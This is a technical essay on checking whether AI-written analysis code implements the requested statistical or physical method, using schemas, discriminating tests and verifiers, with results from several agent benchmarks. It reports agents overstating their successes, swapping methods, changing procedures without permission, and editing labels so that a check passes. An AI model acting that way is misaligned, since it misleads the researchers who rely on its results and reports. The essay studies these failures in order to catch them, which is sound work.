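An agent can use the right method and still get a wrong number. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and missed the target. Random variation or different hardware could explain some of these misses, but Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same machines for comparison. None of the four agents used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Stronger agents in the study were less likely to leave a reimplementation unchecked, but they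 measured the wrong artifact about as often as weaker ones. For seven papers, the released configuration or model description gave a different setting from the paper, which would also mislead a careful human.

In an attempt to reproduce a result for LeWorldModel, a model that learns to predict its environment, a run with such an error passed every check and reported 46.0%. The corrected figure was 84.0%. Because both figures were possible, someone who saw only the total could reasonably have concluded that the original claim was exaggerated. The pattern of the failures revealed the error.

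### What causes the substitutions

None of these studies traces a substitution to a retrieved template, so their rates cannot replace the missing experiment described in the previous section. Some substitutions happened because an agent ignored a clear instruction, others because it filled a gap in a description with a plausible guess or used whatever software was available. The biology agents in OmicsBench, for instance, had no internet access and could not install missing software.

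Generating code without retrieved examples removes only one source of wrong methods, because a model's memory can mislead it in the same way. In OmicsBench, some agents wrote the generic textbook answer without opening the data, or listed well-known genes that the data did not support. A 2026 study of algorithms that models recall from memory found that even the best models still write code that runs but gives wrong output.

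RECLAIM comes closest to testing the effect of existing code, because two thirds of its papers have released code. Agents measured the wrong artifact in 18 of 136 attempts when code, data and trained weights were all available, and in 9 of 132 when the weights were missing. More released material may give an agent more wrong things to measure. The right code was still a clear advantage, as agents ran the authors' main program in 58 of the 73 successful attempts, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures.

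### Checking by running the code and looking

Shaked and Nagisetty describe the usual division of labour in computational biology, in which a scientist delegates a substantial analysis, reviews the result and asks for revisions. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments and decide for themselves which results to trust. How well a researcher can judge the results depends on what they review. Someone who runs the code and looks at the output would notice a crash, an empty table, a negative ratio or a result that plainly contradicts what is known about the subject, but would not notice 2.67 in place of 2.00 unless they already had a good idea of the answer.

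Results can also vary between runs, which a single run doesn't show. Kohler and colleagues had each of two agents repeat 20 papers three times. Between two runs by the same agent, estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25 to 32% of cases. At least one of the two estimates in each such pair was noticeably off, and a researcher who ran the analysis only once would not have seen the discrepancy.

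Asking the agent whether it succeeded is not much better. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

The same study gives some idea of which checks are worthwhile. Small trial runs, which mainly test whether the code works, appeared in 45 of the 73 successful attempts (62%) and 148 of the 299 labelled failures (49%), so their presence only weakly distinguished successes from failures. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they compared the rebuilt part with a number in the paper before running the full experiment.

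## What a check of the output schema catches and what it lets through

Once someone has written an output schema, software can check each result against it in milliseconds, without a language model or a statistician. Analysis tools often pass results as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and describe the expected fields in JSON Schema. These schemas contain no program code, so they can't express every relation between fields. According to JSON Schema's *What is a schema?*, validating a complicated format will therefore probably take two phases, a structural check and then a semantic check in an ordinary programming language. For the risk ratio, the semantic check is the useful one.

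### Building a schema for the risk ratio

Suppose the script adapted from the odds-ratio template also computes a confidence interval and prints this:

```json
{"risk_ratio": 2.67, "ci_low": 1.42, "ci_high": 5.02}
```

The table adds one group of requirements at a time. The last column shows whether the odds-ratio result meets the requirements in that row.

| Stage | Requirement | Example of a rejected result | Odds-ratio result |
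|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and types | Three fields with these names, all numbers | "2.67" as text, or the key "odds_ratio" | passes |
| Ranges | Ratio above 0 and inside its interval | −0.40 | passes |
| Units and denominators | No unit; 100 people in each group | A count of treatment cycles instead of people | passes |
| Counts and intermediate values | Events and risk in each group, consistent with the ratio | A ratio that does not equal one risk divided by the other | fails |
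| Named method | A "method" field that contains "risk ratio" | An odds-ratio label left over from the template | passes if the model changed the label |

The first stage catches several mistakes from the adaptation step, including an output key that the model did not rename. It also rejects the unusable ratio that wrong group labels produce.

At the second stage, JSON Schema can require a positive ratio, but comparing the ratio with its interval requires ordinary code. A stricter check would test whether the ratio is halfway between the limits on the logarithmic scale, as it should be. The odds ratio passes that check too, since √(1.42 × 5.02) is 2.67. So does the partly corrected script from the section on adaptation, which reports the right ratio, 2.00, but the wrong interval, 1.06 to 3.76.

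A range based on the data is a little better. No risk can exceed 1, so a risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the control risk. With a control risk of 20%, the limit is 5, and 2.67 is well below it. An odds ratio exceeds this limit only if the treated risk is above 1/(2 − control risk), which here is about 56%.

Units do not distinguish the two ratios because both are pure numbers. JCGM's *kind of quantity*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, notes that two quantities, such as energy and the turning moment of a force, can have the same dimension without being of the same kind. Higgins and colleagues distinguish ratio measures from difference measures, but a field for this coarser distinction would not separate the two ratios either. It would reject a risk difference of 0.20 and accept an odds ratio.

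Requiring the size of each group is still worthwhile. *Resource Evidence*, a format for research results from the health-data standards body HL7, has separate fields for the number of events and the number of participants affected, which differ when one person has the event several times. But the odds-ratio script reads the same 200 people as a risk-ratio script, so it can correctly report 100 in each group. It uses 60 and 80, the numbers of people without the event, only as divisors inside the formula.

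### Reporting the two risks

At the fourth stage, the script has to report more of its working:

```json
{
  "risk_ratio": 2.67,
  "treated": {"events": 40, "people": 100, "risk": 0.40},
  "control": {"events": 20, "people": 100, "risk": 0.20}
}
```

A short program can then recompute the ratio:

```python
def check(r):
    t, c = r["treated"], r["control"]
    assert abs(t["risk"] - t["events"] / t["people"]) < 0.001
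    assert abs(c["risk"] - c["events"] / c["people"]) < 0.001
    assert abs(r["risk_ratio"] - t["risk"] / c["risk"]) < 0.01
```

The last line fails because 0.40/0.20 is 2.00. This is the first stage that rejects the odds ratio, and it doesn't require anyone to read the script.

The first two comparisons are also needed because a model might fill the "risk" fields with the template's odds, 0.667 and 0.25. Both are between 0 and 1, and their ratio is 2.67, so the last comparison would succeed. The first comparison would fail because 40/100 is not 0.667. The checker can also use the counts to recompute the interval. The result, 1.26 to 3.17, would not match the interval from the partly corrected script.

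Rounding can defeat the check when events are rare. If the script reports risks of 4% and 2% only as 0.04 and 0.02, the true risk ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.0. A checker that allows for this rounding can't reject an odds ratio of 2.04 reported as the risk ratio. The script can avoid the problem by reporting whole counts.

Clinical trials already have a standard that allows this kind of working to be recorded. It is the Analysis Results Standard from CDISC, an organisation that sets data standards for clinical research. Under it, a result can be linked to the operations it was calculated from, with each one labelled as numerator or denominator. The record for a risk ratio would need two levels of these links. At the top level, the risk ratio and the odds ratio both divide a figure for the treated group by a figure for the controls. The treated group's denominator differs only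 at the level below, where it is 100 people for the risk and 60 for the odds.

### Why a method field is only a claim

A "method" field seems the most direct solution, and standards bodies have defined such fields. HL7's format has one for the type of statistic, with relative risk as its example. *Relative Effect Type* (2022), a draft code list from the German university medicine network Netzwerk Universitätsmedizin, has separate codes for the hazard ratio, odds ratio, relative risk and incidence rate ratio. CDISC requires every analysis to reference a method.

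A code like this removes ambiguity between people who use different names for the same statistic. It also catches one version of the error, in which the template's owner wrote the odds-ratio code into the template and the model leaves it there. A schema that accepts only relative risk will reject that result.

But the model that renamed the function can also change the code. The request and the schema both specify which value to write, and nothing connects the field to the formula. A repair loop makes this more likely, because the easiest way to fix an error such as "expected relative risk" is to edit the label. HL7's format also records separately whether a feature of the statistical model was planned and whether it was applied, but both entries still depend on whoever fills in the record.

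Descriptions written by AI systems are often wrong about the accompanying code. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports 95 mismatches between method and code across 25 AI-written papers. In some, the code implemented a different class of algorithm from the one in the paper. For example, the paper might describe a search guided by a language model when the code applied a fixed rule and never called one. *Beyond the Text* (2026) discusses a repository described as improving estimates of treatment effects by giving the model each person's estimated probability of treatment. The evaluation code ran but implemented a different strategy, an S-learner.

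Asking another model to judge the description does not help if that model never sees the code. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent's report described a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another, but the code contained no such catalogue. A language model graded the report and gave it full marks on every dimension.

None of these cases involved a retrieved template, and audits that look for mismatches don't estimate how often an ordinary method field is wrong. The cases do show that a checker should prefer numbers it can recompute, since the two risks limit what the ratio can be and the label doesn't.

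### Valid form and wrong values

When a language model writes the JSON itself, constrained decoding can guarantee that the output fits the schema by blocking any token that would break the required format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that this raised the share of valid output to 100% in five small models, which had ranged from 78.6% to 92.9%. It fixed numbers written as text and misplaced fields, but not failures to follow the instructions, such as leaving out a required call. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the remaining problem "wrong answer, valid schema" and warns that a rigid format can leave a small model less room to work out the answer.

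Larger models have a similar gap between valid output and correct values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the output with a known answer. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text taken from images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

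The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the serious errors. "United States" counts as wrong when the answer is "American", and a correct list in a different order can lose most of its points. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and they work for a company whose model is in the ranking. Their benchmark also tests copying facts from a text, which involves no statistical method.

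### The Eurostat benchmark

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured the same gap for analysis code. The benchmark has 30 requests for figures from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, such as the difference between female and male unemployment or household consumption as a share of GDP. Every request names the dataset to use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a Python program that fetched the data and printed a JSON object with the result, unit and filters it applied.

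Necula ran every request three times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs. In the first, the model had one attempt and received only the request, the dataset name and the output contract, which describes the JSON the program must print. In the second, it also received a metadata card that listed the dataset's dimensions and explained its codes and units. The third and fourth conditions kept the card and allowed up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, the model received diagnostic messages in the third condition, while in the fourth it received the original request again with no sign that the attempt had failed.

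A run counted as exactly correct only if the program ran, its output was valid, and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all correct. If the output was valid but any of those five was wrong, the run counted as a silent error.

| Condition | Valid output | Exactly correct | Silent errors among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 46 of 71 (64.8%) |
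| With metadata | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 (51.1%) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) |
| Metadata, three attempts, diagnostics | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |
| Metadata, three attempts, no diagnostics | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 (76.7%) | 18 of 87 (20.7%) |

Without the metadata, nearly two thirds of the results that passed the schema were wrong, and in the best condition one in five still were. The diagnostics had no detectable benefit beyond that of the extra attempts, but the 95% interval for the difference is −12.2 to 13.3 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

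The extra attempts mainly helped with programs that had previously produced no valid output. Compared with a single attempt with metadata, three attempts with diagnostics gave 23 more correct answers. Runs without valid output fell by 21, but silent errors fell by only two, as expected from a loop that retries only after a visible failure. Some of the gain is also specific to this benchmark, because its safety checker had rejected 15 of the 21 failed programs for importing Python's standard "sys" module.

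The silent errors changed in kind once the model had the metadata:

| First thing wrong with the valid output | Request only | With metadata | Three attempts, diagnostics | Three attempts, no diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 39 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Unit | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Values | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Filters select the population, the period and the measure, so a script with a wrong filter often measures the wrong quantity, such as current-price GDP instead of real GDP. Giving the model information about the data before it wrote any code almost eliminated these errors. This is encouraging for search tools like DARE that record what each function needs, although Necula's agent received the right card every time and did not have to search for it.

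Most of the remaining silent errors are wrong shapes or units. With three attempts, these made up 15 of 21 errors when the model received diagnostics and 13 of 18 when it did not. A schema written for the individual request could reject many of them. For instance, if unemployment falls from 8% to 6%, the change is 2 percentage points or 25%, and the schema could specify which the user wants. But someone has to make that decision for every request, and a model can change the unit's label without changing the calculation.

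These rates come from one model and 30 requests. No run used a retrieved template, so the rates measure how often code written from scratch passes a schema check with a wrong result.

### When the contract rejects correct answers

Necula first ran the benchmark with an incomplete output contract, which required six named fields but did not specify how to label the entries in a ranking or whether to give a unit as a code or in words. Programs wrote entries such as {"geo": "RO", "value": ...} for Romania, but the scoring program accepted only the key "code". They also wrote "CP_MEUR" where the scoring program required "million euro". Results with the right countries, order and figures were therefore marked wrong.

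| Condition | Incomplete contract | Complete contract |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| With metadata | 44.4% | 51.1% |
| Metadata, three attempts, diagnostics | 53.3% | 76.7% |

Necula then rescored the old outputs, accepting any key for the code. This raised the figure in the bottom row from 53.3% to 74.4%, so the missing instruction explains nearly all of the difference. The rescoring also made the advantage of three attempts over one statistically significant, which it had not been under the incomplete contract.

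The strictest schema is therefore not always the safest, because each added requirement can reject correct results if the model was not given it. In an agent with a repair loop, this would send a correct script back for changes, and the model might break the calculation while fixing the label. The staged schema for the risk ratio has the same weakness, so the prompt should state all its field names and whether a risk of 40% appears as 0.40 or 40.

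### Checking each step as well as the answer

A schema for the final result applies only after the analysis is over. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) moved some checks into the analysis itself. The study began with an audit of DS-STAR, a data-science agent that repeatedly verifies its own work. Of 580 runs that scored zero on three benchmarks, 405 had returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

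The RADAR system gives the agent eight typed operators, which are fixed kinds of steps with named arguments. For example, Scan loads a table, Probe lists the values in a column, Query runs a database query and Answer submits the result. The system records what each step received and returned, and checks the next query against these records before running it. If a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the real values. If the agent has seen only part of the column, the system allows the filter, because the value could be in the rest.

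RADAR also rejects column names that none of the inputs contain, and joins that have no rule for pairing the two tables' rows. In one task, DS-STAR had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without a pairing rule and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. RADAR stopped the same join before it ran, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. At the end, the Answer operator works much like an output schema, checking that the result has the declared type and that any required files meet the task's rules.

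Across 1,054 tasks, the number of silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR. Runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. The types of error did not improve equally:

| Share of delivered results | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Any silent error | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation of the data | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Output errors, such as a result in the wrong form, fell by 45.7%. Transformation errors fell the most, and by a rough calculation from these percentages, they account for about 80 of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided. A join that multiplies rows leaves traces that software can compare with the inputs, but a wrong scope usually doesn't. For example, an agent that analyses 2023 when the user meant 2024 is using a year that exists in the table, and every operation it performs is valid.

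The checks explain only part of the improvement. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, their feedback and the automatic repairs, RADAR made 377 silent errors. When they instead removed the initial evidence drawn from the source files, it made 409, about as many as DS-STAR. As in the Eurostat benchmark, knowing what the data contained mattered at least as much as checking the output. The audits cover only runs that scored zero, so they leave out partly correct results.

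A wrong-method template would likely pass RADAR's checks. The odds-ratio script uses columns and groups that exist, needs no join, and returns a number, as declared. Neither the operators nor the answer check specifies which denominator to use in a risk ratio.

### Deliberate faults in saved results

In *XScientist*, Luo (2026) tested a schema against known kinds of faults. Luo ran 20 small machine-learning analyses on a public breast cancer dataset and saved each as a package with its code, metrics and a graph of the experiment's history. Luo then made six copies of every package and put one fault in each. The table shows how many of the 20 faulty copies each check rejected.

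| Check | Altered code | Altered metric | Loop in the graph | Link to a missing step | Missing code | Wrong field type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Structure | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Integrity | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Replay | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The schema check rejected every wrong type and nothing else. It accepted altered metrics because they were still numbers. The integrity check caught the altered metrics by comparing the contents with a stored fingerprint, and replay caught them by running the code again. All four checks accepted the 20 intact packages.

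Luo designed these faults to match particular checks, so the counts don't measure how common such faults are. The faults were also in records that somebody changed after the analysis. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to files, caught all 120 faulty copies too. Neither fingerprints nor replay would help with the odds-ratio script, because nobody has changed it since it ran and running it again still gives 2.67.

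### What a pass is evidence of

A pass is evidence for the right method only if wrong methods pass less often than right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 adapted scripts compute the risk ratio, 20 compute the odds ratio, and all 100 print valid output. The first three stages of the schema accept all 100, so the chance that an accepted result is right is 80%, the same as before the check. The comparison with the two risks rejects the 20 odds ratios and raises that chance to 100%, provided the scripts have no other errors.

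In the Eurostat figures, a valid output was right 35% of the time when the model had only the request, and 79% of the time when it had the metadata and three attempts without diagnostics. Someone who saw only the result and a note that it had passed the schema check could not have told which rate applied.

A failed check is more informative than a passed one because it identifies a specific fault, as long as the contract was complete. A passed check can still narrow the search for an error. *DATUM* (2026) describes a spatial reasoning system in which a language model turns text into typed statements and ordinary software checks the logic. Every number must appear in a quotation from the original text. These requirements "check form, not meaning", but if a wrong conclusion passes them and the logic check, the error must have arisen when the model interpreted the text. Similarly, if the ratio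 agrees with the reported counts, any remaining error in it must come from the counts or from the schema's author misunderstanding the request.

A script that counts treatment cycles instead of women can still report events, totals, risks and a ratio that agree with one another. To detect the error, the checker has to count the women in the original data or compare the totals with a figure from another source.

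The checker also has to be able to recompute the result from the reported values. Dividing two raw risks doesn't give a risk ratio adjusted for age, so the checker would have to refit the regression. Otherwise, someone has to read the code to see which method it uses, or run the script on data for which the requested method and its likely substitutes give different answers.

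## How to check that the code implements the requested method

A checker can read the code to identify the method it implements, run the script on data chosen to expose the wrong method, or compare the script's result with a second program's. These checks have different requirements and miss different errors.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | A specification, and a person or program able to work out what the code computes | Code it cannot interpret, and wrong data fed into the right formula |
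| Discriminating tests | Small datasets with known answers, and a list of likely substitutes | A substitute that happens to give the right answers on those datasets |
| Independent implementation | A second program, written from the request without the template | Errors that both programs share |

### Data that separate the two ratios

A *discriminating test* is an input on which the requested method and its likely substitutes must give different results. Several tests that a developer might naturally choose for a risk-ratio script are not discriminating. The last column of the table covers another mistake, dividing one event count by the other without accounting for the group sizes.

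| Treated | Control | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Ratio of event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 2.000 | 2.004 | 2.000 |
| 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 2.00 | infinite | 2.00 |
| 40 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

A test with equal risks can't show which ratio the script computes, because both ratios are then 1. It would only expose a script that subtracts the risks, since the difference is 0.

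When events are rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio differ by 0.2%, so a test that allows a 1% error accepts both. Even when the data separate the two ratios, a loose tolerance can let the wrong one pass. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to estimate causal effects, then compared each estimate with that of a reference program on the same data. Of the 426 programs that ran, 15.5% failed at the default tolerance of 50%, including some that returned no usable estimate. At a tolerance of 10%, 27.2% failed. An odds ratio of 2.67 is 33% above the risk ratio of 2.00, so it would pass at the default tolerance and fail at 10%.

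The fourth row has the same people as the third, with events and non-events exchanged. This turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, from 2.67 to 0.375, because exchanging the counts turns (a/b)/(c/d) into (b/a)/(d/c). The risk ratio changes from 2.00 to 0.75, whereas its reciprocal would be 0.50. A checker can therefore run the script twice, once with the event column reversed, and multiply the results. The product is 1 for an odds ratio and, in this example, 1.5 for a risk ratio. The check doesn't require a known answer, so it also works on the user's own data.

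The product test fails when the two risks are equal or add up to 100%, because the product of the two risk ratios is then also 1. With risks of 80% and 20%, for instance, the risk ratio is 4 and becomes 0.25 after the event and non-event are exchanged. Exchanging the treated and control groups instead does not distinguish the risk ratio from the odds ratio, since it turns both into their reciprocals.

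In the fifth row every treated person has the event, so the odds-ratio script divides by zero and prints infinity. Some statistical routines avoid this by adding 0.5 to every count, which would give 201. Both results are easy to distinguish from 2.00.

The script that ignores group sizes gives the right answer in the first five rows, including the running example, because the groups in those rows are the same size. It gives a wrong answer only in the last row. Passing a test rules out a substitute only if that substitute would have failed the test, so whoever writes the tests has to think of the likely mistakes. The tests should also compare the confidence interval, which can be wrong even when the ratio is right.

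### A test for an adjusted ratio

A discriminating test also works for a risk ratio adjusted for age if its author builds data in which the answer is the same at every age:

| | Treated | Control | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 20 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Older people | 240 of 300 | 40 of 100 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

A log-binomial regression with treatment and age group fits these counts exactly and returns 2.00. If a careless repair leaves the logistic regression in place, the script returns about 4.1, which lies between the two odds ratios. A script that ignores age compares 260 of 400 with 70 of 400 and returns 3.71, so the same dataset exposes that mistake too.

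This check does not distinguish log-binomial regression from Poisson regression, because both return 2.00. If the user specifically asked for one of them, someone has to read the code or compare other output, such as the standard errors.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends a related technique, the perturbation test. The auditor changes one assumption, constant or data item and runs the check again. If the check still passes although the item should matter, the program did not use it. For example, if an auditor shuffles the ages in the table above and the ratio stays exactly the same, the script is probably ignoring age.

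### Why a search for the method's name fails

Looking for the method's name in the code is the simplest check, but it accepts the renamed odds-ratio script and would reject a correct function called "relative_risk".

A check of the formula has to recognise every correct way of writing it. A script can compute the risk ratio as (a/(a+b))/(c/(c+d)), rearrange this into a(c+d)/(c(a+b)), or average a column of zeros and ones in each group and divide the averages. A program would have to trace each variable back to the data and then determine whether two expressions are equivalent. This is feasible for a short script, but ordinary Python allows too many variations for it to work in general. A language model can read any of them, although variable names may mislead it, as the renaming experiments suggest.

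The task is easier in a language that builds every calculation from a fixed set of parts.

### Reading equations off a simulation file

MOOSE is an open-source program for simulating physical processes such as heat flow, the bending of solids and the movement of water through rock. The user writes an input file listing ready-made objects. Each "kernel" object adds a known term to the governing equations, and each boundary-condition object sets the conditions at an edge. If the user leaves out a heat source, the file is usually still valid and MOOSE solves the equations without it. The result is a plausible temperature map for a different problem.

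Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, used this structure to build a verifier that needs neither a simulation run nor a language model. MOOSE looks for the solution u that makes a sum of terms equal zero:

Σₖ rₖ(u) + Σ_b r_b(u) = 0

The first sum has a term for each kernel and the second a term for each condition on the flow across a boundary. Conditions that fix a value at the boundary constrain u directly. The verifier rebuilds the problem in these steps:

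1. It looks up each kernel in a table that gives the type of term, such as diffusion or a source, and how to find its coefficient.
2. It follows references to materials and functions to get the coefficients' values.
3. It records the boundary and initial conditions, and whether the simulation is steady or changes over time.
4. It puts the result into a standard form. Two diffusion terms with coefficients 2 and 3 on the same variable and region, for instance, become one term with coefficient 5.
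5. It pairs each item with the corresponding item in a reference specification and compares them.

Each comparison ends in one of three verdicts. *Satisfied* means that the items match, with numbers equal to within one part in a million. *Violated* means that an item is missing, extra or different. *Unresolved* means that the verifier cannot determine whether the items match, perhaps because the file uses an object that is not in the table or sets a coefficient through a formula the verifier cannot evaluate. A file passes only if every check is satisfied and the verifier could interpret all its parts. This rule is sensible for any identity check, because otherwise unfamiliar code could pass simply because the verifier was unable to read it.

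### How often simulations run with the wrong equations

Song and colleagues tested models on MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests, each with a reference file written by an expert. The requests describe the physics in words and do not name MOOSE objects. No model received a retrieved template, so the results measure errors in code that models wrote from scratch.

| Model | Satisfied | Unresolved only | Violated, out of all files that ran |
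|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 27 | 59 of 145 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 13 | 66 of 112 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 6 | 55 of 91 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 8 | 73 of 110 (66%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37 | 9 | 97 of 143 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75 | 18 | 40 of 133 (30%) |

The first three models worked from the request alone, and between 41% and 60% of their runnable files encoded a different problem from the expert's. The three newer models first wrote out a specification for the code, but 30% to 68% of their runnable files still had violations.

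"Runnable" here includes files that only started a solve or showed no error within two seconds. But among the first three models' files that ran to completion, the share with violations was nearly as high, at 39 to 56%. More importantly, Song and colleagues ran the OpenAI models with reasoning turned off and took one answer per request. The same models might do considerably better with reasoning turned on.

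Most of the violations were substantial. Of the 180 runnable files with violations from the first three models, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition; some had both. Only seven were wrong solely in the size of the region or the time span. Song and colleagues solved a subset of the files and compared the results with the experts' solutions. The result was off by more than 1% for 56 of 63 files with violations, compared with 6 of 48 files that satisfied every check.

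The exceptions show that an identity check does not measure accuracy. One file marked as a violation had replaced the equation for an elastic bar with an equivalent diffusion equation, so its answer was right and the verdict was a false alarm. Two files marked as satisfied contained the right equations but were off by about 100%, because they, like the experts' files, divided space into cells too large to resolve a thin layer where the solution changes sharply.

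### Testing the verifier

A verifier can be wrong too, so Song and colleagues tested it on altered copies of the expert files. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming variables, reordering blocks or splitting one term into two that add up to it, and the verifier accepted them all. A simpler program that compared objects and parameters directly flagged 742 and accepted only the files with reordered blocks. A strict comparison with a reference script would likewise reject most correct alternatives for the risk ratio.

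The researchers also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 as violations, marked nine as unresolved and could not rebuild any equation for the other 18.

The result is impressive, but the audit covers a favourable case. The researchers chose the types of change, and the altered files came from experts whose kernels were almost all in the table. A verifier for statistics would need a similar table of methods. It could plausibly handle calls to standard regression functions, where the link function identifies the type of ratio. Handwritten arithmetic like that in the odds-ratio script would be harder to check.

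### When the specification is wrong

Users ordinarily have no expert file to compare with the generated one, so Song and colleagues had each model extract a specification from the request, write a file, and repair it once. In one version of the experiment, the model received the verifier's report, with lines such as "expected 30.0, found 1.0" for a coefficient. In another, it received only an instruction to review the file against the request and the specification it had extracted.

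For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, the verifier's report gave worse results than the self-review because the verifier checks the code against the model's reading of the request. Suppose the request gives a coefficient of 1, and the model correctly writes 1 in the file but 30 in the specification. The report then lists the correct value as a violation, and the model changes it to 30. In 28 of the 35 files that got worse for GPT-5.4 mini, the model introduced a real violation while removing a supposed one. For all three models, more files ran after repair with the report than after self-review, so a check that only tested whether the code ran would have favoured the report.

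The researchers then corrected the extracted specifications in stages and repeated the repairs. The table shows GPT-5.4's average score against the expert reference, where 1 means every check is satisfied.

| Specification errors corrected | After self-review | After the verifier's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| All that could be corrected | 0.826 | 0.864 |

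The other two models showed the same pattern. Once the researchers had corrected all the specification errors they could, the report was better than self-review for all three models. Self-review barely improved, even though the model saw the same corrected specification. This suggests that deterministic comparison is useful as long as the specification is right. GPT-6 Sol benefited from the report even before these corrections, using its own specifications, so the harm is not inevitable.

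Discriminating tests and independent implementations also depend on reading the request correctly. The expected answer in a test is 2.00 only because someone decided that the user wants a risk ratio. If a model misreads the request and thinks the user wants an odds ratio, it will write tests with an expected answer of 2.67, and a correct script will fail them. A second program written from the same misreading will agree with the first, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

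Code can still be wrong when the specification is correct. Zhang and colleagues had nine models commit to a design for an analysis and then implement it. The models got both the estimate and its standard error right in 15.0% of cases. When the researchers replaced the models' designs with reference designs, which included details such as the type of standard error to use, the figure rose to 51.5%, and the remaining failures came after the design stage.

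Eigner and colleagues propose fixing the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim with one that is easier to confirm. If a request has two readings that could lead to different conclusions, the system runs both as separate claims and a person decides which was meant. For instance, a user who asks for "the relative effect of the treatment" could receive both a risk ratio and an odds ratio, each labeled. This is more useful than checking against a guess at what the user meant. Even expert specifications need review. Song and colleagues had to correct 38 terms in 34 of their 220 reference files.

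### Auditing experiments against a contract

Many research programs are too varied for a table of known terms. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system that tries to check whether an agent reproducing a machine-learning paper has run the right experiment. It starts from a contract, a structured file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, methods, comparison methods and expected results. An agent then works through eight steps, from finding the data to writing a report, and the system checks the numbers, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code.

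Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions and found at least one serious fault in 17. The agent left out part of the experiment in 16 runs, changed the procedure without permission in six, and omitted or replaced a central part of the method or comparison in five. Some runs had several faults. In one, the agent was supposed to start from a trained version of PEGASUS, a model for summarising text, but it trained the model from scratch on a small dataset instead. The program ran, and PEGASUS performed worse than the models it had beaten in the original paper, but this result provided almost no evidence about the original claim.

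The code check is weaker in the appendix's algorithm than in the main text's description. According to the main text, the system compares the generated program's structure with that of the reference method, using a graph of which functions call which. The algorithm in the appendix only searches the file "main.py" for the names of required modules and passes if it finds them all. In the running example, if the contract required "risk_ratio", the renamed odds-ratio script would pass. The sample contract, for a document-search method, lists no required modules, so this check would have nothing to search for.

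There are similar gaps at the other two levels. The main text describes a numerical check of whether results are close to the paper's, but the appendix algorithm only checks that entries for the right datasets and methods exist. The language model that reviews the logic receives the claims and the agent's report, but not the code. In a separate improvement step, the agent is instructed to compare its own code with the contract. This is a form of self-review, and a model may also have written the contract, as GPT-4.1 did for the sample contract.

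Yu and colleagues also measured what each level contributes. The average score fell by 5.5 points without the review of the logic, by 1.6 without the code check and by 0.7 without the numerical check. The researchers also removed instructions from the agent's prompt, so the drops cannot be attributed to the missing checks alone. For example, the version without the code check also skipped the search for reference code. ABE-Ralph is good evidence that runnable experiments can depart from their instructions, but much weaker evidence that software can find these departures by inspecting code.

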